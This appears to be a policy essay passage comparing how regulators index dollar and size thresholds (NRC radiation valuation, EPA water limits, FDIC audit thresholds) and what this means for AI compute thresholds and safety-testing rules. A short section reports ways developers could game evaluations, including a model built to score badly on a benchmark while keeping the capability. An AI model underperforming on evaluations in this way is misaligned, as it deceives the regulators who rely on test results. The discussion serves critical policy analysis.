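The value of a statistical life is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If each of 100,000 people would pay $30 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk, together they would pay $3 million to prevent one expected death. In 1995, the agency multiplied that $3 million value by a risk of 7.3 × 10^-4 per person-rem. This gave $2,190 per person-rem, which it rounded to the nearest thousand, $2,000.

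The NRC used that value for more than 25 years. Staff began asking other agencies about their methods in 2009, the commissioners approved an update in 2013, and the NRC published the final version in February 2022. That version raised the value to $5,200 in 2014 dollars, using $9 million for a statistical life and a risk of 5.8 × 10^-4. Analysts also have to try $2,600 and $7,800 to see whether their conclusions change.

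Consumer prices rose about 55% from 1995 to 2014, so a simple price index would have raised the $2,000 figure only to about $3,100. Most of the remaining increase came from higher estimates of what people would pay to avoid risk. The risk figure fell, partly because the new one counts only deaths from cancer.

The agency now updates the value every year with this formula:

new value = base value × price growth × (income growth)^0.5

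The NRC takes price growth from the consumer price index and income growth from a published series on weekly earnings. The exponent of 0.5 means a 10% rise in income increases the value by about 5%. In the NRC's example, prices rose 0.65% and earnings 3.7% between 2014 and 2016, which raised the best estimate from $5,200 to $5,300. The agency now rounds to two significant figures because its old practice of rounding to the nearest thousand would have hidden a change that small.

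The formula may contain an error of its own. It specifies real (inflation-adjusted) income growth, but the earnings in the example appear to be in ordinary dollars. The calculation would then count inflation one and a half times. If prices and pay both rose 30%, real incomes wouldn't have changed and the value should rise to about $6,800, but the formula would give about $7,700. Over two years of low inflation, the effect disappears in rounding, which may be why it is easy to miss. Someone outside the agency would need to check that an index for AI uses the right data series.

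Yearly updates can't correct the science behind the base value, so the NRC also plans to reassess the value's two components periodically. It will revise its guidance and regulations if the reassessment would change the value by more than $1,000 per person-rem. Revising regulations can be hard. The 1975 regulation on radioactive waste systems still contains the interim $1,000 value, and applicants for reactor licences must use it until the agency completes a formal rulemaking. By 2014, inflation had reduced it to about $230 in 1975 dollars.

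An outdated dollar value can lead an agency to reject a worthwhile improvement. Suppose a filter costs $300,000 and prevents 100 person-rem. Its benefit is $200,000 at the old dollar value and $520,000 at the new one, so the agency would reject it at the old value and could approve it at the new one. The NRC nevertheless expects that redoing its past analyses would change few decisions, if any. It says the dollar value was only one consideration, that staff relied more on other factors when costs and benefits were within about a factor of five of each other, and that the cost of modifying plants had also risen. This is plausible, but the NRC is judging its own record and didn't redo the analyses.

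Combining a yearly formula with an occasional reassessment would suit AI well, particularly for dollar amounts such as penalties. The second factor of the calculation would be harder to estimate. Radiation scientists have an estimate of deaths per person-rem, with a 90% interval that spans a factor of about 3.6, but AI regulators have no comparable estimate of harm per operation or per model. They could therefore keep the dollar value they place on preventing harm current and still not know how much safety to require.

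### Drinking-water limits

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits on contaminants in drinking water. By law, each limit must be as close as is feasible to the level with no expected harm to health, and the EPA must consider cost when deciding what is feasible. Cheaper treatment or more sensitive measurement can therefore justify a stricter limit.

The Safe Drinking Water Act requires the EPA to review every regulation at least once every six years, according to the agency's *Six-Year Review of Drinking Water Standards*. Under the Act's anti-backsliding rule, a revised requirement must protect people at least as well as the one it replaces, so the EPA couldn't relax a limit just because treatment became more expensive.

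The agency has completed four rounds of reviews.

| Review | Regulations reviewed in detail | Candidates for revision |
|---|---|---|
| First, 2003 | 69 | 1 |
| Second, 2010 | 71 | 4 |
| Third, 2017 | 76 | 8 |
| Fourth, 2024 | All existing regulations within the review's scope | 0 |

In the second round, EPA (2010) looked for new health assessments, changes in technology, or other reasons for a revision that would strengthen protection. It identified four candidates for revision, including acrylamide and epichlorohydrin, which can enter the water during treatment. EPA's *Six-Year Review 3 of Drinking Water Standards* gives the figures for the third round, and *Six-Year Review 4 of Drinking Water Standards* reports that EPA found no additional candidates in the fourth.

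A candidate is only a regulation that the agency thinks it should consider revising. Of the 13 candidates, only the first seems to have led to a completed revision. In 2013, ten years after naming it as a candidate, the agency replaced its limit on coliform bacteria in general with one based on *E. coli*, which is better evidence of contamination by sewage. The agency has also revised its rules on lead, but through a separate process.

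It is hard to tell whether there were so few changes because the limits were good or because the reviews were weak. Many limits concern chemicals whose effects scientists have studied for decades, so most reviews should end without a change. EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations* (2024) describes the duty as deciding which regulations, if any, are appropriate for revision. The agency can therefore meet its six-year deadline by deciding to revise none. If it does identify a candidate for revision, it still has to write a new regulation, and the review deadline doesn't cover that work.

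The anti-backsliding rule also gives regulators a reason to hesitate before adopting a limit, because they can't easily relax it later. Humphreys (2024), in *Regulating Contaminants Under the Safe Drinking Water Act (SDWA)*, describes concerns that new limits may raise communities' costs without a commensurate gain in health. Critics made this complaint about the agency's 2024 limits on six PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals. In May 2025 the agency announced that it would keep the limits on two of them and rescind the other four. Environmental groups argued that the anti-backsliding rule forbids rescinding them.

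An AI law could improve on the six-year review by setting separate deadlines for the assessment and the decision that follows. For example, an agency that found a required test no longer worked might have nine months to replace the test or publish its reasons for keeping it.

An anti-backsliding rule would be harder to transfer to AI. For a single contaminant, a lower limit is always at least as protective as a higher one. AI requirements are rarely so easy to compare. Raising the EU's compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 would look like backsliding because it would release some models from testing, but it might increase protection if officials used the time saved to examine more dangerous models. Replacing one test with a different one would be just as hard to judge. The rule would work best for simple minimums, such as the number of tokens in a hacking test.

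### Bank size thresholds

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits at US banks, exempts smaller banks from some of its rules. In 1993 it required banks with at least $500 million in assets to have an independent yearly audit. In 2005 it set a separate threshold of $1 billion for the more demanding requirement that an outside auditor also examine the bank's controls on its financial reporting.

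Neither number changed with inflation. A bank could therefore cross a threshold because prices had risen, even if its real size was the same. The corporation adopted a rule in November 2025 to correct this, which took effect on January 1, 2026. It raised the audit threshold to $1 billion and the controls threshold to $5 billion, and indexed both:

new threshold = old threshold × (consumer prices now ÷ consumer prices at the last adjustment)

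The series is the government's consumer price index for urban wage earners and clerical workers. The corporation adjusts the thresholds every two years, or after one year if prices have risen by more than 8% since the last adjustment. At 3% inflation, the $1 billion threshold would become about $1.06 billion after two years and $1.34 billion after ten.

The increases made before indexation began matter much more than the indexing formula. Consumer prices a little more than doubled between 1993 and 2025, so raising the audit threshold from $500 million to $1 billion roughly restored its original real value. Inflation since 2005 would have raised the other threshold from $1 billion to only about $1.65 billion. The corporation raised it to three times that amount, an extra increase that would take about 37 years of 3% inflation to match. There may be good reasons to spare banks of that size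 an expensive examination, but they have little to do with inflation.

The index also won't keep the same share of banks below the threshold, because bank assets can grow faster than prices. A bank with $900 million in assets that grows 5% a year will have about $1.47 billion after ten years, above the indexed threshold of $1.34 billion. Indexing to total bank assets would keep the share steadier, but all banks could then grow riskier together without any new bank crossing the threshold.

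The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 showed that a bank's size is an unreliable measure of its risk. A 2018 law had raised the main threshold for the Federal Reserve's stricter supervision of large banks from $50 billion to $250 billion in assets. Silicon Valley Bank, with about $209 billion, was below the new threshold. It failed because it had put much of its customers' money into bonds that lost value when interest rates rose, and many depositors withdrew their money at once. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that weaker requirements had contributed to the failure. Adjusting either threshold for inflation wouldn't have identified the risk from the bonds and withdrawals.

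The banking formula is a good model for the revenue thresholds in state AI laws. It uses a public index of consumer prices, adjusts the threshold on a known schedule and has a provision for unusually high inflation. Legislators should debate any increase in the starting threshold separately, so that a large exemption isn't mistaken for a routine adjustment. The formula is a poor model for compute thresholds, because consumer prices don't follow the price of compute.

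### The five cases compared

The last column distinguishes rules that followed the danger to the public from those that followed the burden on companies.

| What the regulator adjusted | What it followed | How often | Danger or burden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer speed above which exporters needed a licence | No formula; mainly the computers on the market | Seven times from 1993 to January 2002, then a new unit in 2006 | Mostly burden |
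| Minimum strength of encryption | The expected cost of an attack | End dates announced years ahead, with some extensions | Danger |
| Dollar value of avoiding a person-rem | Consumer prices and earnings, with separate reassessments of the base value | Revised in 1995 and 2022; now yearly | Partly danger: the formula follows the value people place on safety, and reassessment follows the risk |
| Limits on contaminants in drinking water | No index; health evidence and what is feasible, including cost | Reviewed every six years, rarely changed | Danger, but slowly |
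| Bank assets above which audit duties apply | Consumer prices | Every two years, or after one if prices rise more than 8% | Burden |

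## When does a cost index mislead about safety?

A cost index tracks the cost of protection, which can change independently of how much protection the public needs. Tests may become cheaper in a year when models become more dangerous, or a new method of attack may appear while every price stays the same. Cryptographers partly avoided this problem by tracking the cost of an attack, but the AI price series cover chips, tokens and tasks.

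### A simple model of testing and harm

The model below is illustrative, and its numbers are not measurements. Suppose that a developer tests an AI model before release and fixes the problems it finds. Without testing, the model would cause an expected harm of D dollars. Each test run removes about the same share, k, of whatever harm remains, so after e runs:

expected harm = D × exp(−k × e)

Each run costs c dollars. Another run is worthwhile as long as it prevents more harm than it costs, so the best number of runs is:

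e* = ln(k × D ÷ c) ÷ k

Let D be $100 million, k be 0.02 and c be $10,000. The first run prevents about $2 million of expected harm. After about 265 runs, $500,000 of expected harm remains, and another run would prevent 2% of that, or $10,000, which is what the run costs. The developer should stop there, having spent $2.65 million.

If the cost of a run falls from $10,000 to $1,000, the best number of runs rises to 380, while spending falls to $0.38 million. Suppose instead that the cost remains $10,000 but the potential harm rises tenfold, to $1 billion. The best number is again 380, but spending should rise to $3.8 million. The cost index stays the same in this case, so a regulator relying on it would see no reason to change anything.

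The two answers match because the best effort depends on D divided by c. A cost index follows only c.

The table shows what happens to three rules written when 265 runs was the right number. "Harm left" is the expected harm that remains after testing.

| Rule | Runs if cost falls tenfold | Harm left | Runs if harm rises tenfold | Harm left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best effort, recalculated | 380 | $50,000 | 380 | $500,000 |
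| 265 runs | 265 | $500,000 | 265 | $5 million |
| $2.65 million | 2,650 | Almost none | 265 | $5 million |
| $2.65 million, indexed to the cost of a run | 265 | $500,000 | 265 | $5 million |

The indexed rule is equivalent to requiring a fixed number of runs, which is useful when testing becomes more expensive. If a run cost $20,000, an unindexed $2.65 million would buy only about 132 runs and leave $7 million of expected harm, while the indexed sum would still buy 265.

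When tests become cheaper, the rule fixed in dollars wastes about $2.3 million on runs that find almost nothing, and the other two require somewhat too little testing. When harm rises, each of the three rules saves the developer $1.15 million by omitting 115 runs that would have prevented $4.5 million of harm.

These figures depend on generous assumptions. Real test runs often find the same problem repeatedly, so each one may not remove a constant share of the harm. If the remaining harm were instead D ÷ (1 + k × e), a tenfold fall in cost would raise the best number of runs from about 660 to about 2,190. The best number would still depend on D divided by c, but it would change by a very different amount when the cost fell.

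The model also counts only expected dollars, so a society that especially fears catastrophes would want more testing than it implies. It also treats D and k as known, but a regulator couldn't simply put official figures into the formula. Heim and Koessler consider risk estimates the ideal basis for deciding on mitigation measures, but too immature to settle those decisions yet.

The least realistic assumption is that D, k and c change separately. Cheaper computing can change all three at once.

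### Cheaper compute for attackers

Cheaper compute lets more people train or run a model like an existing one, though it doesn't make the existing model itself more dangerous. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, open models that run on a personal computer trail frontier models so closely that almost anyone will probably be able to use a new frontier capability, without restrictions, within a year of its appearance.

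Running a model also takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training but only a few to run, and that the weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte. That would fit on a portable drive. Once copies are circulating, a government that finds it has tested too little can't easily correct the mistake.

Suppose that a tenfold fall in the price of compute makes each test run ten times cheaper, but also gives ten times as many people the means to cause the same harm. The best number of test runs is now 495. A regulator that cut the testing budget in line with the cost index would still require only 265. That would leave $5 million of expected harm, compared with $50,000 after 495 runs.

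Cheaper compute helps defenders too. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) suggest that responsible work at the frontier can give others time to prepare defences before a capability spreads. If defenders use that time well, D could fall. Officials would have to judge this for each kind of risk, and they can't get the answer from a price series.

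### An index of the wrong item

An index can also track the price of something other than the test. Token prices can fall while the cost of testing the newest model rises, and the skilled labour a test needs may not get cheaper.

In the model, suppose that $2,000 of each $10,000 run pays for computing and $8,000 pays for specialists. If computing becomes ten times cheaper, a run still costs $8,200. If a regulator used a compute index to cut the $2.65 million budget tenfold, the new budget would cover only 32 runs and leave about $52 million of expected harm. A regulator therefore needs to know what share of the cost is computing before choosing an index, but developers don't have to report this.

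Training costs have a similar problem. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. These are rough figures based on press reports of the company's projections. Yet GPT-5's final training run was probably smaller than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5. An index of final training runs would have made leading models look cheaper to build, even though the company's spending on research and development compute had almost doubled.

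An index of training costs also leaves out the computing a model uses after release. According to Pistillo and colleagues, this can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude for a widely used system. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a much smaller gap, with inference using about four times as much compute as training, but expects inference's share to grow.

Different kinds of model may also need different indices. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that specialised biology tools take about 100 times less compute to train than general-purpose models. A regulator that tracks only the cost of large language models could miss a change that matters much more in biology. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) recommends comparing models only with others of a similar kind.

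### Spending without learning

If a rule requires a developer to spend a certain amount, the developer can meet it with cheap tests that reveal very little. Suppose a different kind of run costs $1,000 but removes only 0.1% of the remaining harm. For $2.65 million, the developer can do 2,650 of these runs and report ten times as much testing as before. The expected harm left is about $7 million, compared with $500,000 after 265 good runs.

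No frontier AI law seems to set a spending target, so there is no direct evidence of developers padding their spending to meet one. Hooker makes the closest argument by applying to training compute Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. She compares rules based on a single measure to Soviet production plans, which rewarded factories for quantity and led to goods so poor that people often discarded them immediately.

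Heim and Koessler describe more direct ways companies could game evaluations. A company could choose tests it expects to go well, or design a model that scores badly on a benchmark but still has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. They discuss rules triggered by a high capability score, but the same incentive would exist under a spending target, since an informative test is more likely to reveal something that delays a release. How often this would happen is unknown, but the possibility is a good reason to avoid judging safety work by its cost alone.

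### Capability without the training compute

Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI's GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet outperformed it on many useful tasks, including coding and search. Transformer reports the same comparison but cites Epoch AI, so there is only one outside estimate here.

The explanation is how OpenAI divided compute between pre-training and post-training. In pre-training, a model learns from a very large body of data. In post-training, the developer improves its behaviour and skills, for example by rewarding correct reasoning. Until about September 2024, most developers used 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. New reasoning methods then made extra post-training much more productive.

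Epoch AI illustrates the saving with a model that costs about $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, $2 million of post-training could achieve the same performance after $20 million of pre-training. The total would fall from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch AI calls the tenfold saving in pre-training a rough estimate that is based on limited data and varies with the benchmark.

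A law that covered models costing more than $100 million to train would include the $202 million version and miss the $22 million one, although they perform equally well. Indexing the $100 million to the price of compute wouldn't help, because the price of an operation hasn't changed.

A threshold tied to the largest training run could miss such models too. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, according to Epoch AI, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, while the compute in the largest runs was growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest run would have grown about 56-fold, and a threshold that started at a tenth of GPT-4's compute and grew at the same rate would have ended at more than five times GPT-4's compute, which is more than most of the best models used.

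Heim and Koessler anticipated part of this in 2024. They cited estimates that post-training improvements could raise performance as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute, and suggested that regulators could add a roughly tenfold margin for future improvements. The tenfold saving from reasoning methods falls within their range, but it alone would have used up the whole margin.

Their advice to count only pre-training has held up less well. They argued that scaling laws describe pre-training, that later training usually added only about 1% to the total, and that measuring compute again for every fine-tuned version would be impractical. The 1% figure is now out of date. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training for reasoning could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, the $2 million in its example would reach $200 million, the original cost of pre-training, in eight months.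 The EU's broader method of counting is safer here, though it takes more work.

That growth is also why Epoch AI expected the low-compute gains to last not much more than a year, and thought GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. The link between compute and capability may therefore weaken for a time and then recover, but a developer could release several important models in the meantime.

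Distillation and extra inference compute also weaken the link. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* recommends counting inference compute in any measure of performance. It is uncertain how much training compute inference compute can replace. The example in *Beyond Training* implies 99%, but that figure is an assertion, not a measurement.

### Jumps between reviews

Prices usually change gradually, but a dangerous ability may appear suddenly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems. Pistillo and colleagues report that later versions began to do much better at about 2 × 10^22 training operations. Researchers have seen similar jumps on other tasks, at different amounts of compute.

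Some researchers argue that these jumps come from how testers score the answers. If a model must get every step of a task right to pass, steady improvement on the individual steps can look like a sudden improvement on the whole task. For example, a model that completes each step of a ten-step task correctly 60% of the time finishes the whole task in about 0.6% of attempts. At 80% per step, the figure is 11%, and at 95% it is 60%.

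The danger is just as real under this explanation, since an attacker usually needs every step of an attack to work. But testers could give earlier warning by recording success on each step as well as on the whole task. Reviewers might then see the 80% result and act before the model reaches 95%. Hooker doubts that anyone can forecast such changes from compute, and argues that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale.

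If the potential harm in the model rose tenfold just after a yearly review, each new AI system tested with the old 265 runs before the next review would leave $5 million of expected harm. Updating the cost index daily would not help, because the index doesn't track potential harm.

### Is training compute still a useful proxy for risk?

Hooker argues that thresholds such as 10^25 and 10^26 operations rest on a relation between compute and risk that is uncertain and changing fast. She points out that neither the EU nor the US government justified its choice of number, and that smaller models keep overtaking larger ones. One of her examples is Aya 23 8B, which easily outperformed BLOOM despite having 4.5% as many parameters. Much of the improvement comes from data quality and better training methods, and a count of operations doesn't capture either.

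Her examples are better evidence against setting a permanent number than against using compute as a measure. They compare parameter counts, and a small model trained on a lot of text can use more compute than its size suggests. They also compare newer models with older ones, so they partly reflect improvements in training methods. GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 are a more serious problem for defenders of compute as a measure, because OpenAI released them only months apart.

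Hooker also complained in 2024 that the thresholds covered almost no models then in use. That point is now out of date, but she has continued to make her broader argument. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026) summarises her later essay as arguing that scaling laws reliably predict a model's error during pre-training, but not how well it performs real tasks.

She instead proposes a threshold that moves automatically to cover the top 5% to 10% of each year's models on an index of several risk measures. The EU defines its poverty line in a similar way, at 60% of median income, so that it rises with incomes. This would keep some models under scrutiny every year, but the number would depend on how many models developers released. A percentile threshold also doesn't measure whether the models below it are safe.

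Dean Ball makes a different objection in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. Compute is a cost that AI developers already want to reduce, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so. A bank, by contrast, generally wants to grow, so it has limited reason to stay small to avoid regulation. Ball thinks raising the threshold would limit it to the largest companies, which he believes already take safety seriously, while leaving it unchanged would eventually cover much of the industry.

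Ball would stop using compute thresholds to trigger regulation of models, though he would accept reporting requirements at frontier levels of compute. He prefers changes to existing law where AI creates a gap, voluntary technical standards, and government guidance on red-teaming. His argument relies heavily on large companies continuing to test carefully when the law doesn't require it. According to Epoch AI, competition pushed OpenAI to release GPT-5 without the further experiments and training that more time would have allowed. Similar pressure could lead companies to shorten voluntary testing.

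Even Heim and Koessler, who defend using training compute, call it a "very crude proxy" for risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's errors, fewer errors tend to mean more capability, and more capability tends to mean more risk, but each of these links is loose. They defend compute as a first filter to decide which models need a closer look. Later tests would determine which protective measures the developer must keep.

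Their general principle is that cruder measures should lead to requirements that cost less to meet and are less final. They compare this with US environmental assessments, in which officials first check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and only then carry out a full study. Pistillo and colleagues also describe the threshold as a filter, and want a mechanism for updating it. The two papers aren't independent, since Heim is an author of both.

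Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that without a filter such as a compute threshold, every new model would need expensive tests for dangerous capabilities, which could ruin many start-ups. At $2.65 million each, the figure from the illustrative model, testing 1,000 new models a year would cost $2.65 billion, while testing only the 15 that used the most compute would cost about $40 million. Other possible filters, such as the number of users, often can't be measured until after release.

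### What the filter defence answers

The filter defence deals well with large but harmless models, because the regulator can remove the heavier duties if a model exceeds the threshold but its tests find little danger. The defence also weakens the complaint that 10^25 and 10^26 are arbitrary, since a filter doesn't have to mark the exact point at which models become dangerous. A government still has to choose a sensible number, and Hooker is right that it should explain the choice.

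The defence doesn't adequately address dangerous models below the threshold. A second stage of testing can correct a false alarm, but nobody tests a model that the filter has missed. Distillation, reasoning methods and heavy use of inference increase the number of such models. Transformer suggests also counting compute used for reinforcement learning or inference, or covering models that match the capabilities of those above the threshold. These additions would help, but proposing them concedes that training compute isn't enough by itself.

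Heim and Koessler only partly answer Ball's point about incentives. They reply that a developer using a given training method can't reduce compute without also losing capability, and that better methods are natural progress, not evasion. This is a fair reply to the charge that thresholds are easy to dodge. But a model that falls below the threshold is equally dangerous whether it does so through natural progress or deliberate evasion.

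His dilemma over whether to raise the threshold also remains. The Transformer article deliberately leaves this question out because it is about detecting dangerous capabilities when they first appear, not controlling them as they spread. For a rule that has to last several years, the spread matters just as much. Compute therefore seems a reasonable first filter for new frontier models but a poor one for older capabilities that have become cheap.

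### Safeguards for an indexed requirement

A regulator can still use a cost index to update dollar amounts, as long as other rules account for changes in danger. One such rule is a capability trigger, which applies a duty to any model that reaches a set test result, however little it cost to train. Harned notes that the AI Act already allows for such a trigger.

Such a trigger works only if someone tests the models below the compute threshold. A regulator could screen a sample, such as the 50 best-performing models that the threshold misses. At the roughly $10 a run that AISI paid for its hacking tests, 2,000 runs on each model would cost about $1 million in total. A government could afford that, but the figure covers only hacking tests and excludes staff costs.

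The number of users could be another trigger. The AI Act treats 10,000 registered business users in the EU as a sign that a model has a high impact on the market. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with user numbers to catch the most widely used models. A trigger based on user numbers would come too late to prevent a first misuse, but it would catch a cheap model whose potential harm grew because many people adopted it.

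Rules could also apply when a model uses a large amount of inference compute. *Beyond Training* assesses twenty ways to monitor, verify or enforce such rules, and finds that fifteen could build on technology already in commercial use. None is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself, and the ratings don't cover models that people run on their own hardware. Most of the ratings are one author's judgement, since a second person checked only seven. Rules based on inference compute would therefore suit large commercial services much better than open models.

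A floor would stop an index from reducing testing too far. It should be set in runs, attempts or specialist hours, because a minimum in dollars buys different amounts of testing as prices change. It should also require the tests to be informative. A regulator could check this by planting known weaknesses in a copy of a model and counting how many the tests find. If 50 runs found 63 out of 100, each run would be finding about 2% of the remaining weaknesses, the same rate as in the original example. If they found only 5, the tests would be the cheap, uninformative kind, however much the developer had spent on them.

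Off-cycle reviews would help with sudden changes. Signs of danger should trigger them, such as a serious incident, a model below the threshold matching one above it, or a new method that draws much more capability out of existing models. The arrival of reasoning methods in 2024 would have qualified. The bank rule described earlier brings its next adjustment forward when consumer prices rise quickly, but that provision alone would not have triggered an early review of an AI rule when reasoning methods arrived.

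Finally, an agency should have to explain any reduction in required testing. Reductions are sometimes right, and Heim and Koessler want regulators to be able to remove precautions that prove unnecessary. But the same reduction can leave very different amounts of expected harm. In the original example, if better methods make each run twice as informative, the best number of runs falls from 265 to 150, and the expected harm left falls from $500,000 to $250,000. If instead the tests are no better but cost ten times as much, the best number is again 150, but the expected harm left rises to $5 million.

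The developer's test logs would contain 150 runs in either case, so the agency should have to state whether it is asking for less testing because the tests have improved, because the danger has fallen, or because testing has become too expensive. The history of computer export limits suggests that an independent body should check that explanation before the reduction takes effect.
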